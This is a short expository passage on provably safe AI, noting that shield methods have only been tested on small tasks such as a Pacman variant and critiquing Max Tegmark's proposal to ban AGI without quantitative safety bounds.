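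Shields, the existing methods closest to the proposal, are still a long way from general-purpose AI. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested theirs on tasks such as a version of Pacman. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. An environment described by just thirty yes-or-no facts can have over a billion states.

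In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further than most proponents and proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them. Such a law would have to specify what the bound covers. If it covered only violations of the formal specification in the developer's own model, a tank that kept its water at 40 °C for years could be certified as having zero risk.
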